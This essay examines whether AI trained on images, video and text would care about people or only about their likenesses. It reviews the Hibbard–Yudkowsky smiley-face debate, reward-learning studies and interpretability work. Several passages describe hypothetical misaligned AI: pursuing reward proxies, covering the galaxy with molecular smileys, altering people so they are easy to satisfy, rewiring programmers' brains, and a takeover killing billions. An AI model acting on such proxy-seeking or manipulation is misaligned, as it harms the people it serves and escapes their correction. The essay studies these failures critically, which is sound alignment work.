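# Would AI that learns from images and video care about people or about likenesses of people?

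## Why a new sense might only supply a new stand-in

Large AI models learn mostly from data that people produce. A language model first learns to predict human writing, then is trained further using a score that makes some responses more probable and others less. Many systems now also learn from pictures, video and robot sensors. One question in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, is whether such training could leave a system with some concern for people. Concern here means a standing tendency to act for someone's good, whether or not the system feels anything. If a system did acquire concern, it might be for people themselves or for the words, faces and voices that go along with people in the data.

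### How far a little kindness would go

The hopeful case starts from how few resources an AI would give up by sparing people. A critic commenting on the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that an AI in control of the world would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans. Even a very small regard for humans would then be enough for it to spare them. This is only modestly reassuring, since the same critic still put the chance that a takeover kills billions of people nearer to 50% than to 99%.

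One reason to expect any regard at all is the order in which an AI learns things, which Joe Carlsmith discusses in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* Early training on human text gives an AI concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before later training shapes its conduct, and Carlsmith thinks concepts that are already present are more likely to structure its motives. Natural selection could not direct humans toward spreading their own genes in this way, because until quite recently nobody had that concept.

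In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever concepts its data happen to contain. Even if it did, and spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", it could interpret that phrase in many ways. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. They add that an AI's other preferences would also affect how it treated people. Humans who want to conserve nature would still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to conserve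 humans might likewise want to change them. They distinguish an AI with some human values from one that has all human values at a low weight.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since the critic's arithmetic is about how much an AI cares and the reply is about what it cares for. A trillionth of the universe would be ample for humanity, but only if humanity received it. Carlsmith grants much of the reply for an AI that optimises the far future as hard as it can. He thinks there is more room for error with an AI that follows instructions and turns down chances to seize power, much as an image classifier can be reliable enough for real use while failing on trick pictures that would fool no human. That seems right, though much then depends on which errors the AI makes and whom they affect.

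### From the wrong kind of caring to the wrong object

In most of the futures that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, the AI still attends to somebody, however badly that suits them. A narrower worry is that its concern never reaches anybody. A trace is anything that a person causes or resembles and that a system can take in, such as a sentence, a photograph, a voice or a body shape. A proxy is what the system's concern attaches to instead of the person, because the two went together in training. A language model learns about people only through text, so its concern, if it had any, could settle on grateful messages or on transcripts in which everyone sounds content. The system would behave well as long as contented people were the easiest source of such transcripts, but badly once it could make the traces without the people. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* describes an AI that fails in this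 way and tiles the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

Letting the system see people may not solve the problem, because a photograph is also a trace. It can outlast the person or depict someone who never existed. We can distinguish four kinds of contact that a system can have with people.

- **Text** gives it what people wrote.
- **Recorded images and video** add looks and movement, but nothing the system does can change the recording.
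- **Action** lets it test a guess: it can speak to a figure and find out whether the figure turns round. An exchange in which each side's behaviour depends on what the other has just done is a contingent interaction. The figure may still be an animation in a simulator, and the score may still come from a camera.
- **Action whose effects on people feed back into training** makes an injury or a recovery change what the system learns.

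Better sensors take a system from text to images, but reaching the last item on the list depends on where the training score comes from. Measuring effects on people is itself hard. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o validate nearly anything users told it, though Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

### Traces and training signals

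A training signal is the label, score or reward that grades a learning system's output. The case against relying on sensors alone is about what goes into that signal.

1. A person causes both the text about them and the images of them.
2. Suppose the designers compute the signal from traces alone. Then two ways of behaving that yield the same traces earn the same score, whatever happens to the person.
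3. "Help the person" and "produce the right traces" therefore score alike, and training on that signal gives no reason to prefer the first.
4. Adding images to text makes the signal a function of two traces where it had been a function of one. Step 2 applies to the pair just as it applied to the text.
5. The two aims earn different scores only in episodes where trace and person come apart and where the signal depends on the person.

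Every signal reaches the training computer as data, so a hospital record is a trace too. The test for a signal is whether it would change if the person's condition changed but the picture stayed the same. A hospital record usually passes this test, unlike a label drawn from the picture, which never does.

In a made-up example, a machine sees 1,000 street scenes and must decide in each whether to protect someone. In 980 of them, appearances match the facts, because either a person is in plain view or there is no person and nothing that looks like one. Ten scenes contain a mannequin and no person, and ten contain a person hidden from view, say behind a parked van. Two rules are then scored against two sets of labels, one that annotators assign from the picture and one that investigators assign from what happened to people.

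| Rule | Labels from the picture | Labels from what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Protect whatever looks like a person | 100% | 98% |
| Protect every person | 98% | 100% |

In the 980 ordinary scenes, the rules score the same under either set of labels. Only the other 20 scenes can show which rule the machine has learned, and in those scenes picture labels reward the wrong one. A machine that worked out from a shadow or an earlier frame that someone was behind the van, and acted on it, would lose marks.

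The 98% figure also does not distinguish between two very different mistakes. Ten are cases of misplaced concern, meaning concern for something that is not a person, such as a needless stop for a mannequin that causes a delay of a few seconds. The other ten are missed persons, real people who fail to trigger concern and could die as a result.

Adding a thermal camera would help quite a lot, since most mannequins are cold. If annotators then labelled scenes by shape and heat together, the rule "protect whatever is person-shaped and warm" would score highest. This rule is better than the old one, but it still protects a heated mannequin, and it still misses the person behind the van if the van blocks the heat. The camera would narrow the gap between trace and person, but the labels would still be about traces.

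Signals that do depend on the facts are no guarantee either. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied how reward-based training spreads traits that the reward does not target. For a trait that they can score from a response alone, they derive a short equation, long familiar in evolutionary biology:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s is how strongly a response shows the trait, ω is the factor by which one training update multiplies that response's probability, and ΔT is the resulting change in the trait's average level. A trait spreads if it correlates with whatever the update reinforces, even if it doesn't cause the reward. Two traits that show up in exactly the same responses therefore have the same covariance and rise together, so no amount of such training can favour "helps the person" over "produces the traces" while the two coincide.

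Their experiment shows what can happen when the two differ. They trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with four answer options, each with a hint about what another person had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the hint was right across training runs, then tested each model on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints were right at least 50% of the time followed almost every wrong hint. When training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, the hints had almost no effect.

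This result is discouraging if the hint stands for the trace and the correct answer for the person. The model learned to follow the hint even though the signal depended on the truth and the hint was wrong in half the episodes. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it gains nothing. A hint that is right 50% of the time does help, and following it is probably easier for a very small model than doing the sum. A larger model that could do arithmetic easily might well have ignored the hints. But in the street example, looks and facts agree in 98% of scenes, so looks are a far more useful shortcut than those hints were. Training needs episodes that separate the trace from the person, possibly many of them, and the learner needs a workable way to track the person.

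### The person as the simplest explanation

Neural networks lean towards simple solutions, whereas the argument so far has treated a learner as neutral between rules that score alike. The presence of a person is a very simple explanation of many traces. A learner could explain a face, a voice, a signature and a dent in a car seat separately, or it could use one hypothesis, that a human being is present, to predict all of them and the way they change together. Each further kind of trace makes the single hypothesis simpler by comparison. On this view, more senses would help even if the signal depended only on the traces, because the preference for simplicity would favour that hypothesis over separate explanations.

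Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give the fullest statement of the underlying idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They treat images and text as projections of one reality and propose that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of it. They name three pressures towards convergence: fewer internal representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and the bias towards simplicity grows with model size. As evidence, they report that the better a language model predicts text, the more closely the similarities between items in its representations match those in a vision model trained on images.

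Huh and colleagues also give a proof for an idealised world, covering systems that learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. In such a system, the similarity between observations a and b settles at log[P(a|b)/P(a)], plus a constant. Two things are therefore similar to the degree that meeting one makes the other more likely than usual. If every event yields exactly one picture and one sentence, and each picture or sentence could come from only that event, then pictures and sentences have the same co-occurrence statistics, and a system trained on either reaches the same similarities. Huh and colleagues state that the proof holds only under this condition. A mannequin that photographs exactly like a person violates it, because two different events then yield one picture. They suggest that where observations lose information, convergence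 may go only as far as the information the two inputs share.

Later tests have weakened the evidence. Huh and colleagues compared the ten nearest neighbours of each item in an image model and in a text model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million. The overlap fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, while pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, kept a substantial overlap. With few pictures to choose from, both models match a car with another car, but with millions, the vision model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same make. The models still agree on broad categories. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a related finding by Gröger and colleagues that, after correction for chance, models agree on which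 items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Koepke and colleagues reply that neighbourhoods of that size were coarse to begin with.

This is partly encouraging for concern about people, since text and images probably do lead a model to something like the broad category "person". But the difference between a person and a very good likeness is a fine one, and the agreement breaks down at fine distinctions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that without a criterion for what determines a representation's content, apparent convergence may partly be spurious correlation. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need a more active, task-based analysis of what a system does with a representation as well as how it arranges its inputs.

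A learner that looks for what its tasks have in common could also find the scoring instead of people. Across thousands of varied training tasks, many involve people, but all have a grader. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model of reward-based training. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking likelier to win out if reasoning about how to obtain reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skill does. The essay warns against taking the details too seriously, and its result depends heavily on its assumptions, but it does show that variety need not steer a learner towards people.

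The common-cause argument is strongest where the training data contains no mannequins or hidden people, because then nothing in the data counts against the simpler explanation. It is weaker in the street example with picture labels, where the preference for simplicity has to outweigh a penalty of two points in every hundred.

### Recognising a person and caring about one

Even if the common-cause argument is entirely correct, it would show only that the system has an accurate idea of a person. A machine can protect a mannequin because it mistakes it for a human being. It can also correctly classify the mannequin as plastic and protect it anyway, because protecting that shape earned reward. The second machine scores 100% under picture labels, so improving its vision gives it no incentive to change what it protects.

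Carlsmith makes the same distinction when he grants that an AI can know what a concept means without being motivated by it. He still thinks that having the concept early improves the odds, and he finds it encouraging that current models behave fairly well on inputs somewhat unlike their training data. This is some evidence, but it would be stronger if more of those inputs showed whether a model cares about people or about the traces they leave. Ordinary conversations seldom show this, because the model receives almost nothing but the user's words, and a satisfied message usually comes from a satisfied user.

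Failures of recognition and failures of concern call for different tests. To test recognition, an examiner can show the system a mannequin and ask what it is. To test concern, the examiner has to make the system choose which to protect, for instance a lifelike mannequin in full view or a person it has good reason to believe is behind a van. If the system identifies both correctly and still protects the mannequin, it needs a different training signal, because a better camera would not change its choice.

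## The proposal to train AI on human smiles

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made an early proposal for teaching machines to care about people through sight and sound. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for the journal Computer Graphics, he dismissed fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are always ambiguous. He worried that a machine would search them for loopholes as a clever lawyer might. He wanted machines to love people instead, meaning that they would want people to be happy and prosper.

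He proposed that fairly simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines, as their basic values. Human happiness would reinforce whatever a complex machine had been doing, and unhappiness would discourage it. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat rewarded behaviour.

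Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people. He therefore took as his model a mother who values each child and attends most to whichever one needs her. He also suggested rewarding machines for predicted future happiness and for measures such as health and wealth. A health measure such as a hospital record is a better signal than a smile. In a later wiki entry, *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) leaves all this out and mentions only an early suggestion that AIs learn to recognise pictures of smiling people and treat them as rewards.

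In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's column as an example of technical failure, meaning code that doesn't do what its designers think it does. Suppose engineers train a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. The network might put a tiny drawing of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human. A superintelligence that drew its rewards from that network could then get far more reward by covering the galaxy in molecule-sized smileys than by pleasing people. In the published version, which Loosemore (2014) quotes at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, the AI seems to work well during development and produces catastrophic results only after it has become smarter than its programmers.

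In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario self-contradictory because it requires an AI that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley from a human face.

### A clever planner with a simple reward

The contradiction goes away if the cleverness and the stupidity belong to different parts of the machine. In the 2001 plan, designers fix the happiness recogniser before they attach it to a more powerful system. The planning part can keep learning about people and smileys, while the recogniser still scores pictures as it did when its training stopped. The planner would learn that smileys are not people, but also that the recogniser gives them high scores. The scenario is therefore a coherent objection to the plan that Hibbard published, though that doesn't make this outcome likely.

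Hibbard made one of his two defences in the first of several emails headed *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006). He argued that engineers who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny smileys would certainly not fool it. The recogniser may be that accurate on ordinary pictures, but it would also have to stay accurate against a planner that is cleverer than the engineers and gains by exploiting any mistakes their tests missed.

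Hibbard's other defence was that he had already changed the design. In a 2004 paper he had proposed two sets of learning processes. The first would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. The second would learn how to act, with the happiness recognised by the first set as its reward. Two days after his first email, he repudiated hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version. The AI in this version recognises people as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning how to as people change. It counts the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it never gains by killing an unhappy person. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness and models what makes each individual happy in the long term.

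In the same email, Yudkowsky was asked whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. In his reply, Yudkowsky (2006) chose friendliness. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile, which even a trivial program can do because the two pictures consist of different pixels. But nothing in either picture marks it as a good or bad example. Whether a system treats it as one depends on how the system generalizes from the examples it learned from, and he thought that no amount of computing power would correct the way it generalizes.

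By this point the dispute involved two claims. The first was that the AI would mistake a smiley for a person, which neither man was defending for a superintelligence. The second was that the AI would know the difference and pursue smileys anyway, because its training had rewarded something that smileys also have. As with the mannequin and the hidden person, only forcing the AI to choose between making smileys and making people happy would test the second claim. No system in 2006 could really face that choice, which is partly why the two men kept arguing about the first claim.

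Hibbard answered the second on 15 June. He wrote that people agree widely about what is human, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as they do if its training rewards it for agreeing with them. People differ over hard cases, but nobody thinks that a molecular smiley is a human being. Such agreement does supply the information that the pictures lack, but it reaches a machine as speech or text, so it is another trace. Yudkowsky had already described the equivalent of the smiley for speech, a tiny speaker that chirps "Yes! Good job!"

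The 2004 design is also circular. The recogniser determines who counts as human, and only the people it recognises can correct it. If it wrongly stopped recognising a group of people, their protests would no longer count. Outside checks could catch this early on, while the system's makers could still overrule it.

### The argument of *Magical Categories*

Yudkowsky set out his side at length in *Magical Categories* in 2008. He begins with a story that he could not trace to a source and that may not be true. In the story, Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of forest without tanks. The network then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. It had learned to detect the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny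 ones.

The second batch of photographs could not reveal the problem because it had the same flaw as the first. Yudkowsky thinks the problem arises because far too many rules fit any set of examples. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into two classes. No realistic number of labelled examples could narrow these down to one. Which rule the learner adopts therefore depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well, and that bias may not match what the trainer had in mind. In his 2006 email, Yudkowsky had reversed the tank story, saying that a trainer who wanted a weather detector would have been just as dismayed to get a tank detector.

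Suppose an AI learns from pictures labelled as smiles and from others of frowns, cats, boats and cars. Later, as a superintelligence, it encounters molecular smiley faces. One rule that fits all its training pictures counts them as smiles and another does not, so the pictures give no basis for choosing between the two rules.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay that intelligence requires reliable abstractions. He thought a superintelligence might turn the world into happy faces if that were its goal, but not because it had confused faces with happy people. Yudkowsky answered that even if a superintelligence noticed that a case was unusual, that would not settle how to classify it. The smile of someone who has lost half their face to burns is also unusual, and most people would want to count it. He added that Legg's point works against Hibbard,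 because an AI that is trained to pursue smiling faces and is too intelligent to confuse them with happiness will go on pursuing the faces.

The burned face is a more useful example than the smiley for asking whether an AI would care about people. A recogniser that responds to a smiley only misplaces concern, whereas one that rejects a scarred or paralysed face misses a real person. The second error could happen in ordinary use, long before anybody builds a superintelligence.

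People classify unusual cases partly based on what they value. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. Yudkowsky's harder example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long legal fight. Pictures of living and dead people from Ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody was on life support then. The boundary of a category like "alive" can depend on moral judgements that people make only when they have to decide a new case, so examples collected earlier cannot contain those judgements.

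Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard could convey exactly what he means by a human smile. He argues that the AI would behave well while it was weak, because it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it could build whatever it liked, it could wire a human face into a permanent smile and make copies. Yudkowsky's contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) adds that the early phase would look like experimental evidence that the method works. This argument is better than the one about tanks because the AI makes no mistake about what a smile is, but it assumes that training on smiles produces an AI that pursues smiles as a goal.

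### How well learned categories turned out to work

Neural networks have since learned human categories far better than the counting argument would suggest. In the essay, Yudkowsky made fun of the idea of getting a chess player by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Language models trained on records of games now play chess, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluates positions with a neural network. The enormous number of possible rules has mattered little, because the biases of these networks exclude nearly all of them. Yudkowsky had said that everything depended on inductive bias, and critics reply that he was much too pessimistic about it. Language models also handle his own example correctly, answering no when asked whether it would be good to make tiny molecular smileys.

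Matthew Barnett's essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* considers whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should revise their views, given that OpenAI's GPT-4 followed human directions and kept within moral limits fairly well. Barnett's claim is about how hard human values are to specify, and he does not accuse the MIRI researchers of having thought that AIs would fail to understand those values. He argues that if a model can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an average person, then people already have a usable description of human values that a computer can run. The arguments about complexity had suggested that such a description would be very hard to get.

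Yudkowsky denies that he ever expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. In a preface added in 2024 to his older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he explains that the complexity of human values matters for what we have to get an AI to want. On this view, a language model's good answer about smileys shows little about what the model wants. Training rewarded it for answers that human raters liked, and to produce those it must know what people think of smileys, whether or not it cares.

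Critics object that this reply assumes the model pursues high ratings. A reward strengthens whatever the system was doing when the reward arrived, which need not make the reward its goal. An AI rewarded for making people smile might acquire many habits, such as telling a joke when somebody is nearby, without any general aim of producing smiles. Others answer that training favours compact solutions, and that one aim plus a general ability to plan is more compact than thousands of habits. Researchers disagree about whether training does favour compact solutions.

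Another answer to the critics is that an AI may handle typical cases well and extreme cases badly. An image generator asked for a face will usually draw a convincing one, because it produces something typical of its training data. A system that searches for whatever scores highest as a face may instead find an image that no human would call a face. Good behaviour on typical inputs is therefore weak evidence about how a powerful optimiser would behave, though it is better evidence about the more modest, instruction-following kind of AI that Carlsmith has in mind.

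The critics seem to be right about most of what the 2008 essay says on learning from examples. Much of it is about the difficulty of conveying a category such as "smile", and neural networks now learn such categories routinely. The criticism doesn't apply to the passage about the perfect smile detector, which starts from the assumption that the AI already has the category.

Loosemore also attacks that passage. He sides with Hibbard and suggests a safeguard in which part of the program compares the AI's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this in 2011 and called it an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI meant to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, because an AI that has to check with the programmers before it acts should ask before it rewires anybody. He thinks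 such stories assume a machine that reasons from explicit goals and treats its conclusions as certain. He expects better behaviour from a system that balances many weak constraints at once, as he believes human brains do.

Today's neural networks are closer to Loosemore's second kind of system than to his first, which makes a single-minded smile maximiser less likely. But someone still has to get the right constraints into the network. A rule that the AI must ask first also protects people only if asking cannot become a way of influencing them.

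### Satisfying people by changing them

Hibbard eventually conceded an error, but not the one Yudkowsky had alleged. By 2008 he was proposing that an AI should value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. In September 2012, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he acknowledged that such an AI would maximise its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He described this as an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had already identified. He still thought the smiley scenario was mistaken, but considered it moot now that he had admitted the true error.

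It is not quite moot, because the two errors affect people differently.

| Outcome | What the AI works on | Would perfect recognition of people prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A galaxy of molecular smileys | Objects that are not people | Yes, if only real people can earn the reward |
| Faces wired into permanent smiles | Real people's faces | No |
| People altered so that they are easy to satisfy | Real people's minds | No |

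In the last case, the AI acts on real people rather than mannequins, it overlooks nobody, and everyone it alters is satisfied afterwards. Its reward depends on the person's condition, which a reward taken from a picture would not. Yet most people would object strongly if they heard the plan in advance. So an AI can direct its efforts at real people, not likenesses, and still do something terrible to them.

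A year before the note, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed defining an AI's goal in terms of objects in the world model it learns. Such a goal would be about people, whereas a simpler one might be about the AI's camera images. Hibbard proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent with such a goal would not modify itself in order to be deluded. This is a promising way to stop an AI from pursuing pictures of people instead of people, if its designers can work out which parts of the learned model represent people. It would not by itself prevent the error of 2012, because a person the AI has altered is still a person in the model.

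None of the conditions that Hibbard listed in 2006 forbids altering people either. A flat ban would go too far, because people often want to change, and Hibbard himself looked forward to humans choosing to move their minds into machines. But the conditions need to specify whether the AI should go by people's judgement before or after it changes them. If it goes by what they think afterward, it can change them so that they approve. If it goes only by what they thought beforehand, it may hold them to values they would have outgrown, which is one of the futures that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about. Asking people before each change, and giving them time to refuse, would avoid the worst of both problems, provided the AI doesn't influence their answers.

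### A drawing program that learned from viewers' faces

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) trained a small AI system on people's facial expressions. In *Learning via social awareness*, they argued, much as Hibbard had, that an AI motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely to act against their interests. They started with Sketch RNN, a neural network trained on a large collection of human doodles, which turns a list of 128 numbers into a drawing of something like a cat or a crab. Their method had three steps.

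1. A web app showed people drawings and filmed them through their webcams. An existing network scored each face for expressions such as amusement, contentment, concentration and sadness, relative to that person's average expression.
2. A second network learned to predict these scores from the 128 numbers behind each drawing.
3. A third network learned to adjust the numbers so that the predicted scores improved.

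The researchers ran a pilot with seven people and 30 drawings to find out which facial expressions showed that someone liked a drawing. Higher ratings went with more contentment and amusement (correlations of 0.58 and 0.55) and with less concentration and sadness (−0.58 and −0.41). They then trained the system to increase contentment and amusement and reduce concentration and sadness. The training data were small, with reactions from 28 people to 334 drawings, or fewer than 70 for each kind of object.

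The retraining worked fairly well. In a double-blind test with 76 people, all the expression scores moved in the intended direction, although only the changes in amusement and sadness were statistically significant. In another test, 79 people compared pairs of drawings and preferred the retrained system's drawing 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times, so the retrained system won about 62% of the comparisons. The second test is more convincing because people stated their preferences directly and the result did not depend on the face detector that had supplied the training signal. The retrained system also drew recognizable rhinoceroses, whereas many of the original system's were little better than scribbles.

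The experiment also shows that a smile can have little to do with its supposed cause. Jaques and colleagues noticed that people smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings, and at their own faces in the webcam window. One viewer smiled broadly at a scribble. The researchers also cite earlier work finding that people tend to smile when frustrated. Viewers looked sadder the more sketches they had seen, so the same expression could mean different things early and late in a session.

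The third network had no contact with viewers. It raised a prediction of how a detector would read a viewer's face, and the face was only a rough guide to whether the viewer liked the drawing. Errors could enter at each step, but they stayed harmless because the system had so little data and could only draw. The system appears to have learned, among other things, that people smile more at cats with larger, smiling faces. This is probably because people enjoy smiling cats, although it looks a little like Yudkowsky's prediction.

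The result is good evidence that expressions carry usable information about what people like. It provides little evidence about the later phase in Yudkowsky's story, because this system could get a smile only by drawing something. Yudkowsky and Hibbard would both have expected the system to do well.

Microsoft's *Toward Emotionally Intelligent Artificial Intelligence* describes later research in the same direction, presented in 2019, which used emotion-like internal rewards to help systems learn to make decisions. The nearest commercial successor is Hume AI, which sells a conversational voice system and software that analyses facial expressions. According to Marketplace (2024), Hume AI trained its voice system on podcasts, other media and recordings of its own psychological experiments, and the legal service Lawyer.com uses its technology on a telephone line. Hume AI's product page, *Emotional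 intelligence for any application*, advertises that the voice system learns from users' reactions by "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". Contrary Research's company profile, *Hume AI*, calls the technique reinforcement learning from human expression and describes it more modestly, as tuning outputs towards the qualities that people prefer in a voice.

In Biometric Update's *Robots that know if we're sad or happy are coming*, Hume AI founder Alan Cowen says he wants AI to learn "directly from proxies of human happiness" because he considers the ratings that guide most current AI superficial and error-prone. He has a point about ratings, since a customer's tone of voice can reveal annoyance that the customer would never bother to report. But tone of voice is still only a proxy for happiness. A caller to a helpline may sound calmer because the assistant has solved the problem, or because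 it has persuaded the caller to stop asking, and a reward based on the voice alone would score both calls the same.

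## The same "eye" in prose, code and drawings

In 2006, when Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued over what a network trained on smiles would learn, neither could look inside one to check. Researchers can now do this to some extent by finding features, which are patterns of activity in a network that represent recognisable concepts. In October 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025), a short study of features for parts of a face. It describes a feature that is active on eyes in prose in several languages, in faces made of typed characters (ASCII art) and in drawings written as SVG, a code that describes a picture as a list of shapes. If a model already uses one concept for both words and drawings, seeing images might only give it another way to activate that concept.

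### How researchers find a feature and test it

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, most of which help represent many unrelated concepts. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It converts the list x into a much longer list of feature activations, f = σ(W₁x), and then uses them to approximate the original list as x̂ = W₂f. W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and σ is a simple function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Training favours an accurate reconstruction from only a few active features. The largest autoencoder in the same batch of Anthropic notes has about 524,000 features. Names such as "eye" are labels that researchers give to features after looking at the inputs that activate them.

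Tarng and colleagues had Claude draw smiley faces, deleted any comments that identified the shapes, and recorded the activity of a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5. An @ sign did not activate the eye feature on its own, but it did after a single underscore and some slashes had suggested the top of a head. In SVG, a small circle activated the feature only if a larger circle for the face came before it. When the researchers moved the eyes above the face in the file, the activation disappeared, because the model processes the file in order and had not yet reached the face. The colour of the circles also had some effect, although the researchers call the features resilient to colour changes and don't report the size of the effect.

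The researchers then gave a more capable model, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the SVG code for a cartoon dog. Its "mouth and lips" feature was most active on one of the curves that formed the dog's jowls, and was mostly inactive on the similar curve that formed the tail. But when the researchers moved the mouth and tail curves away from the eyes, the feature became most active on the dog's red collar, and stayed active as far as the bell. The team compares this to pareidolia, people's tendency to see faces in things like clouds or breakfast cereal. The collar was a red rounded rectangle, which could be a mouth in another drawing, and it also came soon after the eyes. Tarng and colleagues leave open whether its appearance or its position mattered.

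They also tested whether features affect what a model draws. They gave the Sonnet model the code for a smiley, asked for a similar picture, and raised or lowered one feature while it wrote, a technique called steering. They had chosen features that were active on plain sentences about, for example, smiles and cats. Lowering a "say smile" feature produced a frown, and lowering it by less produced a straight mouth. Steering the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown, and raising a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. This is the most convincing part of the study, because a feature that was only active on both sentences and drawings by coincidence would not change a drawing in the right way.

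Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting, not as a mature paper. The examples are few and hand-picked, and there are no error rates. More importantly here, every "picture" in the study reached the model as text. The results show that one concept can cover several ways of writing about or drawing an eye, but they apply to camera images only by analogy.

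### A concept of eyes, or of whatever depicts them

On a pessimistic reading, vision would add detail to the model's concept of a person without changing what the concept is about. If a model had learned from text to act for the good of whatever activates its "person" feature, then once it had a camera, faces would activate that feature too, and so would posters and dolls.

On the opposite reading, the feature represents eyes themselves. The word "eye", an @ sign and a line of code for a black circle share no letters or shapes, but here they all stand for eyes. We would expect a model that represents the thing behind its data to use a single feature for all three. This is the common-cause argument again, with some evidence from inside a network.

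The study doesn't show which of these readings is right, because every input that activated the feature was a description or a drawing. A concept of eyes and a concept of anything people would call an eye would both have been active on all of them. A shared concept isn't necessarily a fault. Someone reading a novel uses the same concept for a character's eyes as for a friend's, but still knows that the character is fictional. Whether a model keeps track of a similar distinction matters more than whether its "eye" feature covers drawings.

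A shared response to someone's photograph, drawing and written name is weak evidence of contact with a real individual. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes single neurons that respond to all three in CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match images with captions. Neuroscientists had reported a similar human neuron for the actress Halle Berry in 2005. CLIP also has a neuron for Donald Trump, which fired more weakly for Mike Pence. But one of the best-known examples is a neuron for Spider-Man. There are photographs of actors playing him, drawings of him and a written name, but he is fictional, so the neuron doesn't correspond to a real person who could be hurt.

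The same OpenAI announcement presents CLIP's ability to recognise objects from sketches, cartoons and even statues as a strength. That is reasonable for a system that labels pictures, but it means a standard test of good vision rewards treating a statue like the person it depicts, which matters if the system has to decide whom to protect.

### What a language model gains when it learns to see

Vision may not enrich the concepts a model uses for text. In *A failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) compared two language models with versions of the same models further trained with images. The task was to count the rectangles and trapeziums in a drawing, given either the picture or the coordinates of its lines in shuffled order. The models with vision did well on the pictures but about as badly as the text-only versions on the coordinates. The researchers then trained simple classifiers,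 called probes, to predict the number of shapes from the models' internal activity during the text task. They found no more visual structure in the models with vision than in the text-only versions.

Singh and colleagues narrowed the gap by training a model to reproduce, from text alone, the internal activity it would have had on seeing the picture. The model improved at the text task, even on drawings more complex than those in its training. Counting shapes is very different from recognising people, and a model trained on text and images together from the start might behave differently. Still, a developer can't assume that adding image input will change what a model has already learned from text.

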